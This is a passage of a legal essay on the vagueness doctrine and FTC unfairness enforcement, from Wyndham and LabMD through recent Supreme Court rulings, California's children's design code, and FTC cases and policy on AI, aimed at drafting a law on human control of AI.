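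The FTC put the total at more than 619,000 customers and at least $10.6 million in fraud. It also described the weak security that had let the hackers in. Some hotels stored card numbers in readable text. One hotel connected to the network with an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update. At another, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", after the system's developer.

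The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012. A trial judge refused to dismiss the case, and Wyndham appealed. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the FTC in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015).

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself a victim of criminals. The judges answered that a company can be responsible for harm by criminals if it could have foreseen the harm, and that Wyndham could hardly claim the second and third attacks were unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The judges replied that a supermarket should not expect immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels and fallen.

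### Why Wyndham could not demand certainty

Wyndham's better argument was about notice. The FTC had never issued a general rule listing the security measures companies needed, and Wyndham said the Constitution entitled it to know the agency's requirements with "ascertainable certainty" before it could be held liable.

Courts developed that standard for cases in which they deferred to an agency. A judge who interprets a statute independently uses familiar legal methods to find the best reading, and a company's lawyer can use the same methods to predict it. When judges deferred, however, an agency could adopt any reasonable reading, including one stricter than the best reading. Its choice might depend on technical judgments or on the politics of the president in office. Companies would find that choice harder to predict, so courts required the agency to give them clearer warning.

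Wyndham had undercut its own claim to this protection. By the court's count, it had argued seven times that no FTC decision on data security deserved deference. Its lawyer told the judges that neither the consent orders nor a 2007 FTC guide qualified. The Third Circuit accepted this position and reasoned that, with nothing to defer to, judges had to interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant.

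Under this much lower standard, a civil law on business conduct fails only if it is so vague that it amounts to "no rule or standard at all". The judges then asked whether Wyndham could reasonably have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair. They quoted Holmes's remark in *Nash* about questions of degree.

The judges found that the unfairness test itself gave companies most of the necessary warning. They conceded that it was "far from precise", but thought companies could tell from it that they had to compare costs and benefits: how likely a breach was, how much harm it would do that customers could not avoid, and what stronger security would cost them.

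Suppose a hotel chain stores 100,000 card numbers, and a breach would cost customers an average of $20 each, or $2 million in total. Without a firewall, the chance of a breach is 10 percent a year, so the expected annual loss is $200,000. A firewall costing $30,000 a year would cut the chance to 2 percent and the expected loss to $40,000. By going without one, the chain saves $30,000 a year but exposes customers to $160,000 in extra expected losses, so it fails the test.

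Now suppose the chain has the firewall and is considering a monitoring system that costs $25,000 a year. The system would cut the chance of a breach from 2 percent to 1 percent and save customers $20,000. That is a close call, and in practice nobody knows the percentages this exactly. The judges accepted that close calls exist and held that due process does not entitle a company to a law precise enough to eliminate them.

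Wyndham was not a close case. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewalls at all at critical points in its network and had not encrypted certain customer files. After the second attack, the judges wrote, it should have been "painfully clear" that a court could rule against the company.

### What the guide and the earlier complaints added

The judges treated the FTC's publications as extra support. In its 2007 guide for businesses, the agency had recommended firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to breaches, advised companies to consider encryption, and warned that hackers try default passwords early. It presented none of this as a legal requirement, and the judges agreed that the guide alone could not have given Wyndham ascertainable certainty. But they thought it could still have helped the company see that its security might be unfair.

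Before the first attack, the FTC had also issued four or five complaints accusing companies of unfair data security. The judges compared one of them, a 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, with the complaint against Wyndham and found a close match for every allegation. Both complaints alleged that the company had stored card data in a vulnerable form, used weak passwords and failed to limit access between its computers and the internet.

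This part of the ruling gives Solove and Hartzog only limited support. The judges gave weight to the complaints because the commissioners' vote on each one shows what they believe is illegal. But the judges agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were "of little use" for learning what the statute specifically required, since the companies had admitted nothing and the orders dealt with future conduct.

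The judges also doubted that it was fair to expect businesses in 2008 to have read either kind of document. When they asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult them, its lawyer could not give an example. This doubt did not help Wyndham, because the company had not claimed to be unaware of the documents. An agency enforcing a new law could easily avoid the problem by announcing at the start that companies should read its complaints.

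The court decided only that the lawsuit could continue. It left open whether Wyndham's security was in fact unfair.

### The order against LabMD

LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested patients' samples for cancer. In about 2005 someone violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The manager had marked her documents folder for sharing. For months the folder contained a 1,718-page file on 9,300 people, with their birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes, and anyone on a network of millions of users could download the file.

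In February 2008 a data security company called Tiversa downloaded the file. It then tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were searching for and downloading it. LabMD refused and removed LimeWire. The next year Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

LabMD fought the case instead of settling. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, dismissed the complaint because the FTC's lawyers had not proved that LabMD's security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners reversed the dismissal in 2016. They found that disclosing the file was itself a harm to people's privacy, and ordered LabMD to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. LabMD was no longer operating, but it asked a federal appeals court to throw out the order.

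In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's data security had been unfair, but objected that the Commission's order did not tell the company to stop doing anything in particular.

To show why this mattered, they imagined that a court had issued the same order and that the FTC later tried to enforce it:

1. The FTC says that LabMD's program lacks a certain measure, x, and is therefore not reasonably designed.
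2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x. An equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees.
3. The order does not mention x, so the judge has no way to choose between them. The FTC needs clear and convincing evidence of a violation and cannot provide it.
4. If the judge orders LabMD to add x anyway, the judge has rewritten the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. The FTC can return later and ask for y, and then for z.

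The judge would eventually be helping the FTC run the company. LabMD would also risk a penalty if it misunderstood what the order required. At the time, the penalty was up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day a violation continued.

The objection is stronger against an FTC order than against a jury's verdict that a driver or doctor failed to take reasonable care. A negligence verdict normally compensates someone for harm already done, while an order threatens a company with penalties for disobeying a command. The FTC also writes an order after investigating the company, when it should know which measures it wants. But security threats change, and a detailed list of measures written in 2016 would be badly out of date before a 20-year order expired.

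The ruling also created a problem for the FTC's settlements, which used similar language. Google, for example, had agreed to a "reasonably designed" privacy program. A company that settles gives up its right to challenge the order, so those orders could stay in force. But if the FTC tried to penalize a company for breaking one, the judge might have to resolve the same dispute between experts.

### Whether unfairness needs older law behind it

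The Eleventh Circuit also wrote that a practice that causes substantial injury is unfair only if it violates a well-established standard found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. The FTC had not named the source of its standard, so the judges inferred that it was relying on the common law of negligence.

This requirement is hard to reconcile with the 1980 letter, in which the commissioners wrote that unjustified consumer injury could be enough by itself, or with the limit Congress put on public policy in 1994. The Eleventh Circuit called the 1994 wording ambiguous, but its reading gives outside legal policy a larger role than either text suggests. The court also did not need the requirement to decide the case, because it had assumed that LabMD acted unfairly. Other courts therefore have good reason to give the requirement less weight.

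The FTC would struggle to use the existing ban on unfair practices against companies that erode human control of AI. Negligence law covers careless conduct that injures someone, but it has no settled duty to ensure that people can overrule a machine. A new statute could create that duty.

### A broad prohibition with specific orders

The two rulings came from different appeals courts, neither of which binds the other, but they are consistent. Congress may forbid "unfair" practices and leave companies to judge the close cases, but the FTC may not order one company to be "reasonable" and then seek penalties if the company guesses wrong. Congress writes a statute for everyone before it knows the facts, while the FTC writes an order for one company whose conduct it has already examined. A company under such an order also pays far more for a mistake than one subject only to the statute.

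In both cases the FTC alleged many small failures and claimed that, "taken together", they left personal data without reasonable protection. Wyndham complained that lists like this do not tell other companies which failure was decisive. The Third Circuit thought they could still warn a company with similar failures. The Eleventh Circuit was less accepting of this approach, and suggested that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it might have obtained a narrow order that made LabMD stop its employees from installing unauthorized programs.

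The bank with the loan-ranking system would raise the same problem, because no single step has to be decisive. A broad civil prohibition could probably cover the steps as a whole if it gave the bank a test to apply. But an order to "maintain reasonable human control" would probably fail for the same reason as the order against LabMD. An enforceable order might require the bank to keep two employees on every shift who have the training and authority to suspend the system, and to have each of them do so in a test every three months.

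## 2010 to 2026: courts ask for clearer statutes

In 2015, two months before the Third Circuit let the FTC's case against Wyndham go ahead, the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law as too vague, having tried four times to settle what it meant. Courts have shown similar impatience with vague rules in several other rulings since 2010. In March 2026, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law on children's data that is worded much as a legislature might word a law about AI.

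### Saving "honest services" by shrinking it

Jeffrey Skilling had been chief executive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. One of the charges against him relied on a federal law that makes it fraud to deprive people of their "intangible right" to someone's "honest services". According to the law firm Proskauer, prosecutors argued that he conspired to misrepresent Enron's finances, which inflated the share price, and that he profited through his pay and by selling stock. Prosecutors had no evidence that he took bribes. A Houston jury convicted him on this charge and others, and the judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison.

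Read literally, the honest-services law could make it a felony for an employee to email the boss that he is working and then go to the beach. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the law but read it narrowly. Most honest-services prosecutions had involved bribes or kickbacks, so the majority held that the law covered only those. The Pacific Legal Foundation quotes the Court as saying that a wider reading "would raise the due process concerns underlying the vagueness doctrine".

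JURIST's *Supreme Court limits scope of 'honest service' doctrine* (2010) reports that three justices would have struck down the honest-services law. One of them, Antonin Scalia (2010), objected in *Skilling v. United States* that the older honest-services decisions supplied no "ascertainable standard of guilt", a phrase from *L. Cohen Grocery*, and were not limited to bribes and kickbacks. He noted that when the Court rejected those decisions in 1987, it described them without mentioning bribes or kickbacks.

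According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing*, narrowing the law to save it also meant that prosecutors could no longer charge people who secretly served their own financial interests without taking a bribe, and Congress has more than once considered bills to restore that category. A legislature that relies on judges to narrow a broad law can therefore lose a part it wanted. Judges also need decided cases to identify the law's core, and a new law on human control would have none.

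### When an agency changes its mind

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, lost a Supreme Court case in 2012 because it had applied a stricter policy on "indecent" material to programmes that aired before the policy existed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Unanimous Supreme Court Invalidates FCC's "Fleeting Expletives" Indecency Decisions* (2012) describes swearing by performers on Fox's live music awards shows in 2002 and 2003, and an episode of ABC's *NYPD Blue* that showed an actress's bare buttocks for seven seconds. The FCC adopted the stricter policy, under which a single expletive could break the rules, in 2004.

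The Supreme Court considered the change twice. In 2009 it held that the FCC had not acted arbitrarily in adopting the new policy, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. In 2012 all eight justices who took part ruled for the broadcasters. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, the Court held that the FCC had not warned Fox and ABC before the broadcasts that fleeting expletives and momentary nudity could be indecent. It did not decide whether the new policy was clear enough to apply to later programmes.

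An agency may therefore tighten its reading of a broad term, but it may not penalize people for what they did under the old one. This limit on gradual elaboration is manageable, because an agency enforcing a law on human control could announce each stricter reading and apply it only to later conduct. In 1933 the Court appeared to relax the rule on joint selling, but in 1940 it convicted oil companies without giving them such a transition.

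### Four attempts at "serious potential risk"

Samuel Johnson, a felon, pleaded guilty in Minnesota to having guns illegally. The usual maximum sentence was ten years, but the Armed Career Criminal Act required at least 15 for a person with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The Act's definition of that term included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes using explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Prosecutors said this last clause covered Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun.

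In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), Scalia, now writing for the majority, explained why judges could not apply the clause reliably. They had to ignore what the defendant had done and imagine the ordinary version of his crime. For attempted burglary, one justice might picture a homeowner chasing the burglar and a fight breaking out, while another might picture someone shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running off. Judges then had to estimate how dangerous the imagined crime was and decide whether it was dangerous enough by comparing it with the four listed crimes, which differ widely in danger.

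The Court had tried to fill in the clause case by case. In 2007 it compared attempted burglary with completed burglary, but that method didn't work for crimes unlike any on the list. The next year it asked whether drunk driving was "purposeful, violent, and aggressive". In 2009 it relied on statistics about people who fail to report to prison, but most crimes have no such statistics. In 2011 it used common sense, supported by more statistics, to decide a case about fleeing from police in a car. Lower courts still disagreed about what to measure. Scalia treated these failures as evidence that the clause was hopelessly vague, much as White had treated officials' failed efforts to set a standard in *L. Cohen Grocery*.

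This is a serious warning about filling in a statute gradually. Decisions accumulated, but they did not build on one another as the antitrust cases eventually did. The Court is also more willing to abandon precedent on whether a law is clear enough than precedent on other questions. Scalia reasoned that if a court wrongly declares a law clear enough, confusion in later cases reveals the mistake.

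The government replied that some crimes were plainly dangerous. Scalia doubted that such crimes were easy to identify. Connecticut's crime of "rioting" in a prison, for example, covered any organized disobedience, which could include a food fight. He added that the Court had never upheld a vague law merely because it had some clear applications. It had struck down the Lever Act even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely have been unreasonable. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, relied on the rule that a law must be vague in all its applications to be struck down. Scalia answered that this was not really a requirement, because a court that finds a law too vague strikes it down for everyone.

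A statute still needs the core of clearly covered conduct that the Court looked for in *Hoffman Estates*, but after *Johnson* that core may not be enough. The power-grid example would not save a ban on eroding human control if nobody could tell whether the ban covered a bank that let its loan officers' skills fade.

The majority left ordinary standards such as "substantial risk" alone, because a jury applies them to what a defendant actually did. Scalia also blamed the list of examples. He had written in an earlier case that people understand "shades of red", but not if navy blue is one of the examples. Drafters who add examples to a broad term should check that the examples have something obvious in common.

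### Whether civil laws deserve a looser test

Johnson faced prison, but most laws on business conduct are civil, and *Hoffman Estates* allows civil laws to be less precise than criminal ones. Three years after Johnson's case, Justice Neil Gorsuch challenged that distinction.

James Dimaya, an immigrant from the Philippines, had lived lawfully in the United States since 1992. After he was twice convicted of burglary in California, the government tried to deport him for committing a "crime of violence". Part of the definition covered felonies that by their nature involve a substantial risk of physical force, and judges again had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), five justices struck down that part for the reasons given in *Johnson*.

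The government argued that deportation is civil, so the Court should strike down the law only if it was "unintelligible". Justice Elena Kagan and three colleagues rejected the argument. They accepted that the Court has tolerated more vagueness in civil laws, but said it had long applied the strictest test to deportation because the consequences are so grave.

Gorsuch supplied the fifth vote and went further, seeing no reason why a resident facing deportation should get clearer notice than a citizen who might lose a home, a business license or, through civil commitment, his freedom. Some civil penalties are harsher than the punishment for a felony. He added that English and early American courts had also expected fair notice in civil cases.

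He also objected that vague statutes let police and prosecutors take over the legislature's job by "shaping a vague statute's contours through their enforcement decisions". The FTC developed its data security law in much the same way, though its enforcement was civil.

Gorsuch wrote only for himself. Chief Justice John Roberts and three other dissenters would have upheld the provision, and Roberts saw no need to choose between the civil and criminal tests, so the looser civil test survives. Gorsuch's point about severity is persuasive for civil laws with very large penalties, but much less so for an order to stop a practice. He also complained that the deportation law did not direct judges to an existing body of law or to common experience, which suggests he might accept a broad law that did.

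### California's rules on children's data

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. It applies to businesses that offer online services people under 18 are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect. A trial judge, Beth Labson Freeman, blocked it twice, and the state appealed both times. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on the second appeal on March 12, 2026. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), for all three judges on the panel.

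Most of the problems came from two kinds of wording. One rule barred a business from using a child's personal information in a way it knew, or had "reason to know", was "materially detrimental" to the physical or mental health or "well-being of a child". Other rules restricted automatic profiling, collecting unnecessary data and using data for new purposes, unless the business could show a "compelling reason" why the practice was "in the best interests of children".

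The Act also restricted "dark patterns", which it defined as interfaces with the substantial effect of impairing a user's choice. A business could not use them to steer a child into providing extra data, giving up privacy protections, or doing anything the business had reason to know was materially detrimental to the child.

Only the state attorney general could sue. The civil penalty was up to $2,500 for each affected child if the violation was negligent and up to $7,500 if it was intentional. A single negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a business $250 million. The legislature had given businesses 90 days to fix a violation after a warning, but an injunction had already blocked that provision because it was tied to another part of the Act that the court had found likely unconstitutional.

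### Why the terms failed

The state first gave clear cases of harm to a child's well-being, in which a company used the child's data to connect him with an abuser or to recommend tobacco, alcohol or gambling. Smith called these extreme examples and said the Act gave no guidance on the hard questions, which were about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. Scalia made the same argument about the thousand-dollar sugar.

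The word "a" made this worse, because harm to any single child could count. Suppose a homework app uses children's past answers to decide when to send reminders, and an evening reminder keeps one child in 100,000 awake. If two million children use the app, 20 of them lose sleep. The company can predict that some child will sleep badly, but it cannot tell from the Act whether a bad night is a material detriment, and an official could decide that it is and sue.

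The phrase "best interests" looked safer because California judges have long used it to decide child custody, and Smith accepted that it works there. A family judge hears evidence about one child and, as Freeman had pointed out, chooses among a limited number of arrangements. But the Act required a company to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service. Profiling might help a lonely 16-year-old find a chess club but also keep a nine-year-old watching videos until midnight, and the company could not learn from custody cases how to weigh one against the other.

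This means drafters can't rely on an old legal term to make a new statute clear. California chose a phrase that courts had applied in many cases, but those cases were about making decisions for a known child after a hearing. "Reasonable care" may work better in a new statute, because companies already have to apply it in advance to large numbers of strangers.

Smith's treatment of "best interests" is still open to criticism. The Electronic Privacy Information Center points out in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) that the phrase appears only in exceptions. A company that could not tell whether its profiling qualified for an exception could obey the law by not profiling children by default. Smith did not discuss this. An unclear exception deters some useful conduct, but it leaves a cautious company with a safe course. Under the ban on material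 detriment, the only comparably safe course was not to use children's data at all.

The state's last defence was that the Act required scienter, meaning that a business was liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the harm. A business could therefore act on what it knew. Smith replied that a knowledge requirement cannot make a law clear when it is unclear what the business has to know. He contrasted the Act with a federal drug law that punishes selling pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine ingredient, with reasonable cause to believe that someone will use it to make illegal drugs. A seller may be unsure what the buyer plans, but he knows what making illegal drugs means. The homework company could know exactly who slept badly and still not know whether it had broken the law.

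Mannheimer and Sipe had made similar criticisms of scienter, and in this case they seem right. The dairy in *National Dairy* knew that it was selling below cost and that selling below cost was the test. A law against AI practices that a company has "reason to know" are materially detrimental to human control would have California's problem. The bank would know that its staff approve loans in batches, but not whether that is materially detrimental.

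Freeman had also found the Act vague in requiring businesses to enforce their own published policies, and the state did not ask the Ninth Circuit to review that finding. The duty itself was clear, but it could give businesses good notice only if their policies were specific, and the policies were loose. The *New York Times*, for example, asks commenters to use "respectful language". In *NetChoice v. AG California* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Freeman concluded that the state would have almost unlimited discretion to decide what such words meant.

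### How far the ruling reaches

The Ninth Circuit ruled before any trial and decided only that NetChoice was likely to win on these provisions. A preliminary injunction stops the state from enforcing a law while the case continues. The judges also lifted the injunction against most of the rest of the Act. NetChoice had argued that the whole Act violated free speech, but it had not shown how the Act would apply across the full range of businesses covered.

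Free speech also affected the test for vagueness. Smith quoted the Supreme Court's statement in the FCC case that courts must apply the doctrine rigorously when speech is involved. Freeman had considered vagueness only as a First Amendment claim. It is hard to tell how much speech mattered, because Freeman had rejected NetChoice's separate claim that the data rules violated free speech on their face, and Smith's reasons for finding them vague hardly mention speech. A law on how banks use loan-ranking software would probably get a looser test, but a bank could still point out that nobody had defined the harm.

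The judges treated only some flexible words as defects. The Act requires businesses to estimate children's ages with a "reasonable level of certainty" appropriate to the risks of their data practices, or else give all users the protections meant for children. NetChoice called this requirement vague too. Freeman disagreed but blocked it on free speech grounds, and the Ninth Circuit lifted that block and sent the question back to her. The word "reasonable" probably caused less trouble here because it describes how sure a company must be about a fact, and a company can test how often its estimates are right. A company that still finds the standard too uncertain can give all users the children's protections instead.

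Six months earlier, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), another Ninth Circuit panel had upheld the broad-sounding term "addictive feeds" in a separate California law that restricts such feeds on social media. The judges rejected NetChoice's complaint that the phrase was pejorative and gave no standard. The law covers services that personalize feeds using information about the user. A company's engineers can check whether its software does that without deciding whether anyone is addicted.

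### Redrafting the failed terms

In response to the ruling, supporters of California's Act say the legislature can fix the wording. EPIC argues that lawmakers could remove the vague terms and keep the limits on data collection and manipulation. Privacy World's *The Future of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026) likewise explains that specific wording cures vagueness. Gorsuch had made the same point about deportation, writing that Congress could add crimes to its list or draft a new general clause based on something definite, such as the length of a prison sentence.

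Lawyers disagree about how much redrafting other states need to do. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, warns that the failed terms also appear in other states' children's codes, which may invite new challenges. EPIC says the newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid those terms. EPIC filed four briefs in litigation over the Act and promotes its own model code, so it is not neutral, but its claim about the wording is easy to check.

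Redrafting is slow. More than three years after California passed its Act, the data rules had not taken effect. Redrafting also forces legislators to settle questions they had avoided, such as whether a child's lost sleep is a harm the state should punish. Settling these questions is a large part of what the courts want, but it may lose the bill some votes.

Gorsuch cited an example of redrafting from the English jurist William Blackstone. Parliament had made it a felony to steal "sheep, or other cattle". The word "cattle" then covered many more animals than it does now, so judges refused to give it any effect, and Parliament passed a new law that named bulls, cows, oxen and others. A list worked because the kinds of farm animals were fixed. Because companies can invent new uses for data and AI, laws on these subjects need a general term as well as a list, and the term should be defined by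 something a company can check before it acts.

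## 2021 to 2026: a weaker FTC turns to AI agents

Drafters who put a general term into an AI law must also choose who will decide what it covers. Between 2021 and 2026 the Supreme Court issued six decisions that affect that choice. Congress may still leave details to an agency, but judges, juries and the President now have more say over how the agency fills them in. In the same period, the FTC applied its old ban on unfair and deceptive practices to AI. By autumn 2026 it was investigating companies after AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, had broken into other organizations' websites.

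### Six decisions on who fills in a broad law

*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) limited the FTC's power to recover money. For decades the agency had used a provision that mentions only injunctions to ask courts to make companies repay customers. A lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion this way, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision did not allow such orders. The FTC can still seek refunds, but unless the company broke a specific rule, the agency must first win an order in its own proceedings and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that invents a new unfair practice may therefore keep what it earned before the order. This hurts its customers, but it brings the law closer to the bargain of 1914, when Newlands defended a broad term by pointing to its mild remedies.

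In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. An agency that claims power over a question of vast economic and political significance must point to clear permission from Congress. The word "unfair" is therefore a weak basis for a rule that redesigns the AI industry. This objection applies much less to a case against one company over one practice.

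*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide the meaning themselves and treat the agency's view as persuasive at most, unless Congress has given the agency authority to define the term. This is close to what McReynolds wrote in *Gratz* in 1920. The Third Circuit had reserved the notice standard that Wyndham wanted, "ascertainable certainty," for cases in which judges defer to an agency. If other courts follow that reasoning, companies lost their best argument for stricter notice when *Loper Bright* ended that deference.

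The Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Jarkesy* a day before *Loper Bright*. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges, and the Court held that he had a right to a jury. The FTC lost little, because it already has to go to court for penalties. But Congress probably could not create an AI agency that fines companies in its own hearings for anything resembling fraud or negligence. Juries would have to decide those cases, including the questions of degree that worried the defendants in *Nash*.

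The Supreme Court preserved Congress's freedom to delegate to agencies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes, and the FCC sets how much they pay. Challengers said Congress had given away its power to tax. Six justices disagreed, because the statute described whom the fund should serve and what it should pay for. A law on human control of AI could likewise leave details to an agency if it stated the agency's goal and set limits.

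In March 2025 President Trump removed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service did not fit his administration's priorities, although the FTC Act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six justices held that Congress cannot restrict the President in this way, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected FTC commissioners since 1935 and was decided on the same day as *Schechter*. In 1914 Senator Cummins had been willing to trust a broad word to a commission "at all times under the power of Congress", but the President can now remove any commissioner who interprets that word differently from him.

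The law firm Gibson Dunn expects policy to change more from one administration to the next. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried that the President now controls all the "enormous legislative and judicial powers" that Congress had also given such agencies (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). He wants the Court to return those powers to Congress and the courts, partly by enforcing the vagueness doctrine more strictly.

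Of the six decisions, *Slaughter* probably matters most for gradual elaboration. Solove and Hartzog could compare the FTC's settlements to common law because the agency had stayed fairly consistent under presidents of both parties. It has been less consistent in its work on AI.

### Face scanners, robot lawyers and fake reviews

The FTC's case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, in December 2023, showed how unfairness could apply to an AI system. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. According to the FTC, the software produced thousands of false matches. Employees who received the alerts followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. The agency said Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy or properly trained its staff. The company settled and agreed not to use facial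 recognition for security for five years.

Rite Aid relied on employees to act on the machine's matches, but they often had no good way to tell whether a match was right. The case therefore resembles that of the bank whose staff approve loans in batches. The FTC could bring the Rite Aid case without a theory of human control because innocent shoppers had suffered humiliation and searches they could not have avoided.

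In September 2024 the agency announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases mostly about false claims. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a substitute for a human lawyer. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, treats such cases as routine. He says in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that an express claim that can be proved false needs no new analysis just because it concerns AI.

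A less routine case in the same group involved Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool with an option for producing customer reviews. A subscriber could type a few words and receive a long, specific review full of invented details. The FTC argued that supplying the tool gave others the means to deceive and was itself unfair, though it did not accuse Rytr of posting fake reviews. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the review service, and the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) opened the settlement to public comment.

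Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan recounts Ferguson's argument that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. Ferguson thought that blaming a developer because others might misuse a general tool stretched the law and would discourage innovation. His point about injury was good, since a draft review hurts nobody until someone posts it, and an honest customer may also want help with wording.

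Ferguson became chairman in 2025, and the FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025. It concluded that the original case had not met the statute's requirements and had unduly burdened AI innovation. No court had ruled on the case. A lawyer who advised a client in 2024 to drop a similar tool had read the agency correctly, but the advice was out of date about 15 months later.

The reversal did not deprive anyone of fair notice, because it made the law more lenient. But a future commission could return to the stricter view, and a new president can now appoint one quickly. Under the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling for Fox and ABC, that commission should apply the stricter view only to conduct after the change.

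### The proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, nearly four months after the deadline. Its only two commissioners both approved the notice.

PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* describes the nine-page text in detail. The FTC argues that AI companies advertise their systems as aiming for the best answer possible and customers expect that, so a company that secretly trains its system towards another goal misleads them. Its example is a developer that adjusts factual answers to correct what it regards as "historical injustices". The FTC does not count errors caused by a model's technical limits as deception. A company may pursue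 other goals if it says so prominently and keeps saying so, but a line in the terms of service is not enough.

The statement singles out Colorado's law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027. The FTC argues that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could push a developer to alter accurate outputs so that results look more even across groups. Doing this without telling customers would deceive them. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces the agency's warning that wanting to obey state law would not excuse the deception. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency's claim that a state law requiring deception "obviously conflicts" with federal law.

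The conflict is hard to find. The FTC itself says that disclosure prevents deception, so a company could follow Colorado's law and avoid deceiving its customers by telling them that it does. Sayyed makes this point, as does Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, notes that Ferguson called a version of the FTC's legal theory "an incoherent doctrine" when he represented Virginia. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) adds that a company is more likely to deceive people by ignoring state AI laws than by obeying them.

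A policy statement also cannot override state law, because it is only guidance. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments* (2026) offer a precedent. In 2005 the FCC published a statement of principles for the internet and said it was not adopting rules. Three years later it tried to enforce those principles against Comcast, which had been interfering with customers' file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to any power Congress had given it. The groups also cite *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright*. Setting a national standard for what AI systems say would be a very large power to read into the word "deceptive", and judges would no longer defer to the FTC's reading.

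The proposal has its own notice problem because it gives no test for telling a forbidden aim from a permitted one. The FTC concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". Another footnote exempts some safety refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed objects that an undisclosed safety rule steers a customer away from what she wanted just as much as an undisclosed political aim does. He adds that the FTC's evidence that over 90 percent of users do not check AI answers shows that people rely on the systems, but not what they think developers train the systems to do.

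"Accuracy" is also a poor reference point for much of what AI systems do. The three groups note that doctors can compare a diagnostic program's results with known diagnoses. No such record exists for the best candidate for a job or, in Sayyed's example, the best advice about a marriage. A developer accused of suppressing accuracy would often lack a reference point, as the sugar seller in *L. Cohen Grocery* did.

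The free speech objection is partly right. The groups compare the policy to one that would let officials decide which newspapers had put ideology ahead of truth. They warn that a later commission could use the policy against answers about vaccines or climate science. Moriarty reads the statement more narrowly, as regulating what a company says about its chatbot while leaving the company free to build one with any political slant it discloses. His is the better reading of the legal analysis, but it may not reassure a company facing an expensive investigation. Many companies would probably change the product long before a judge could rule on whether they had to.

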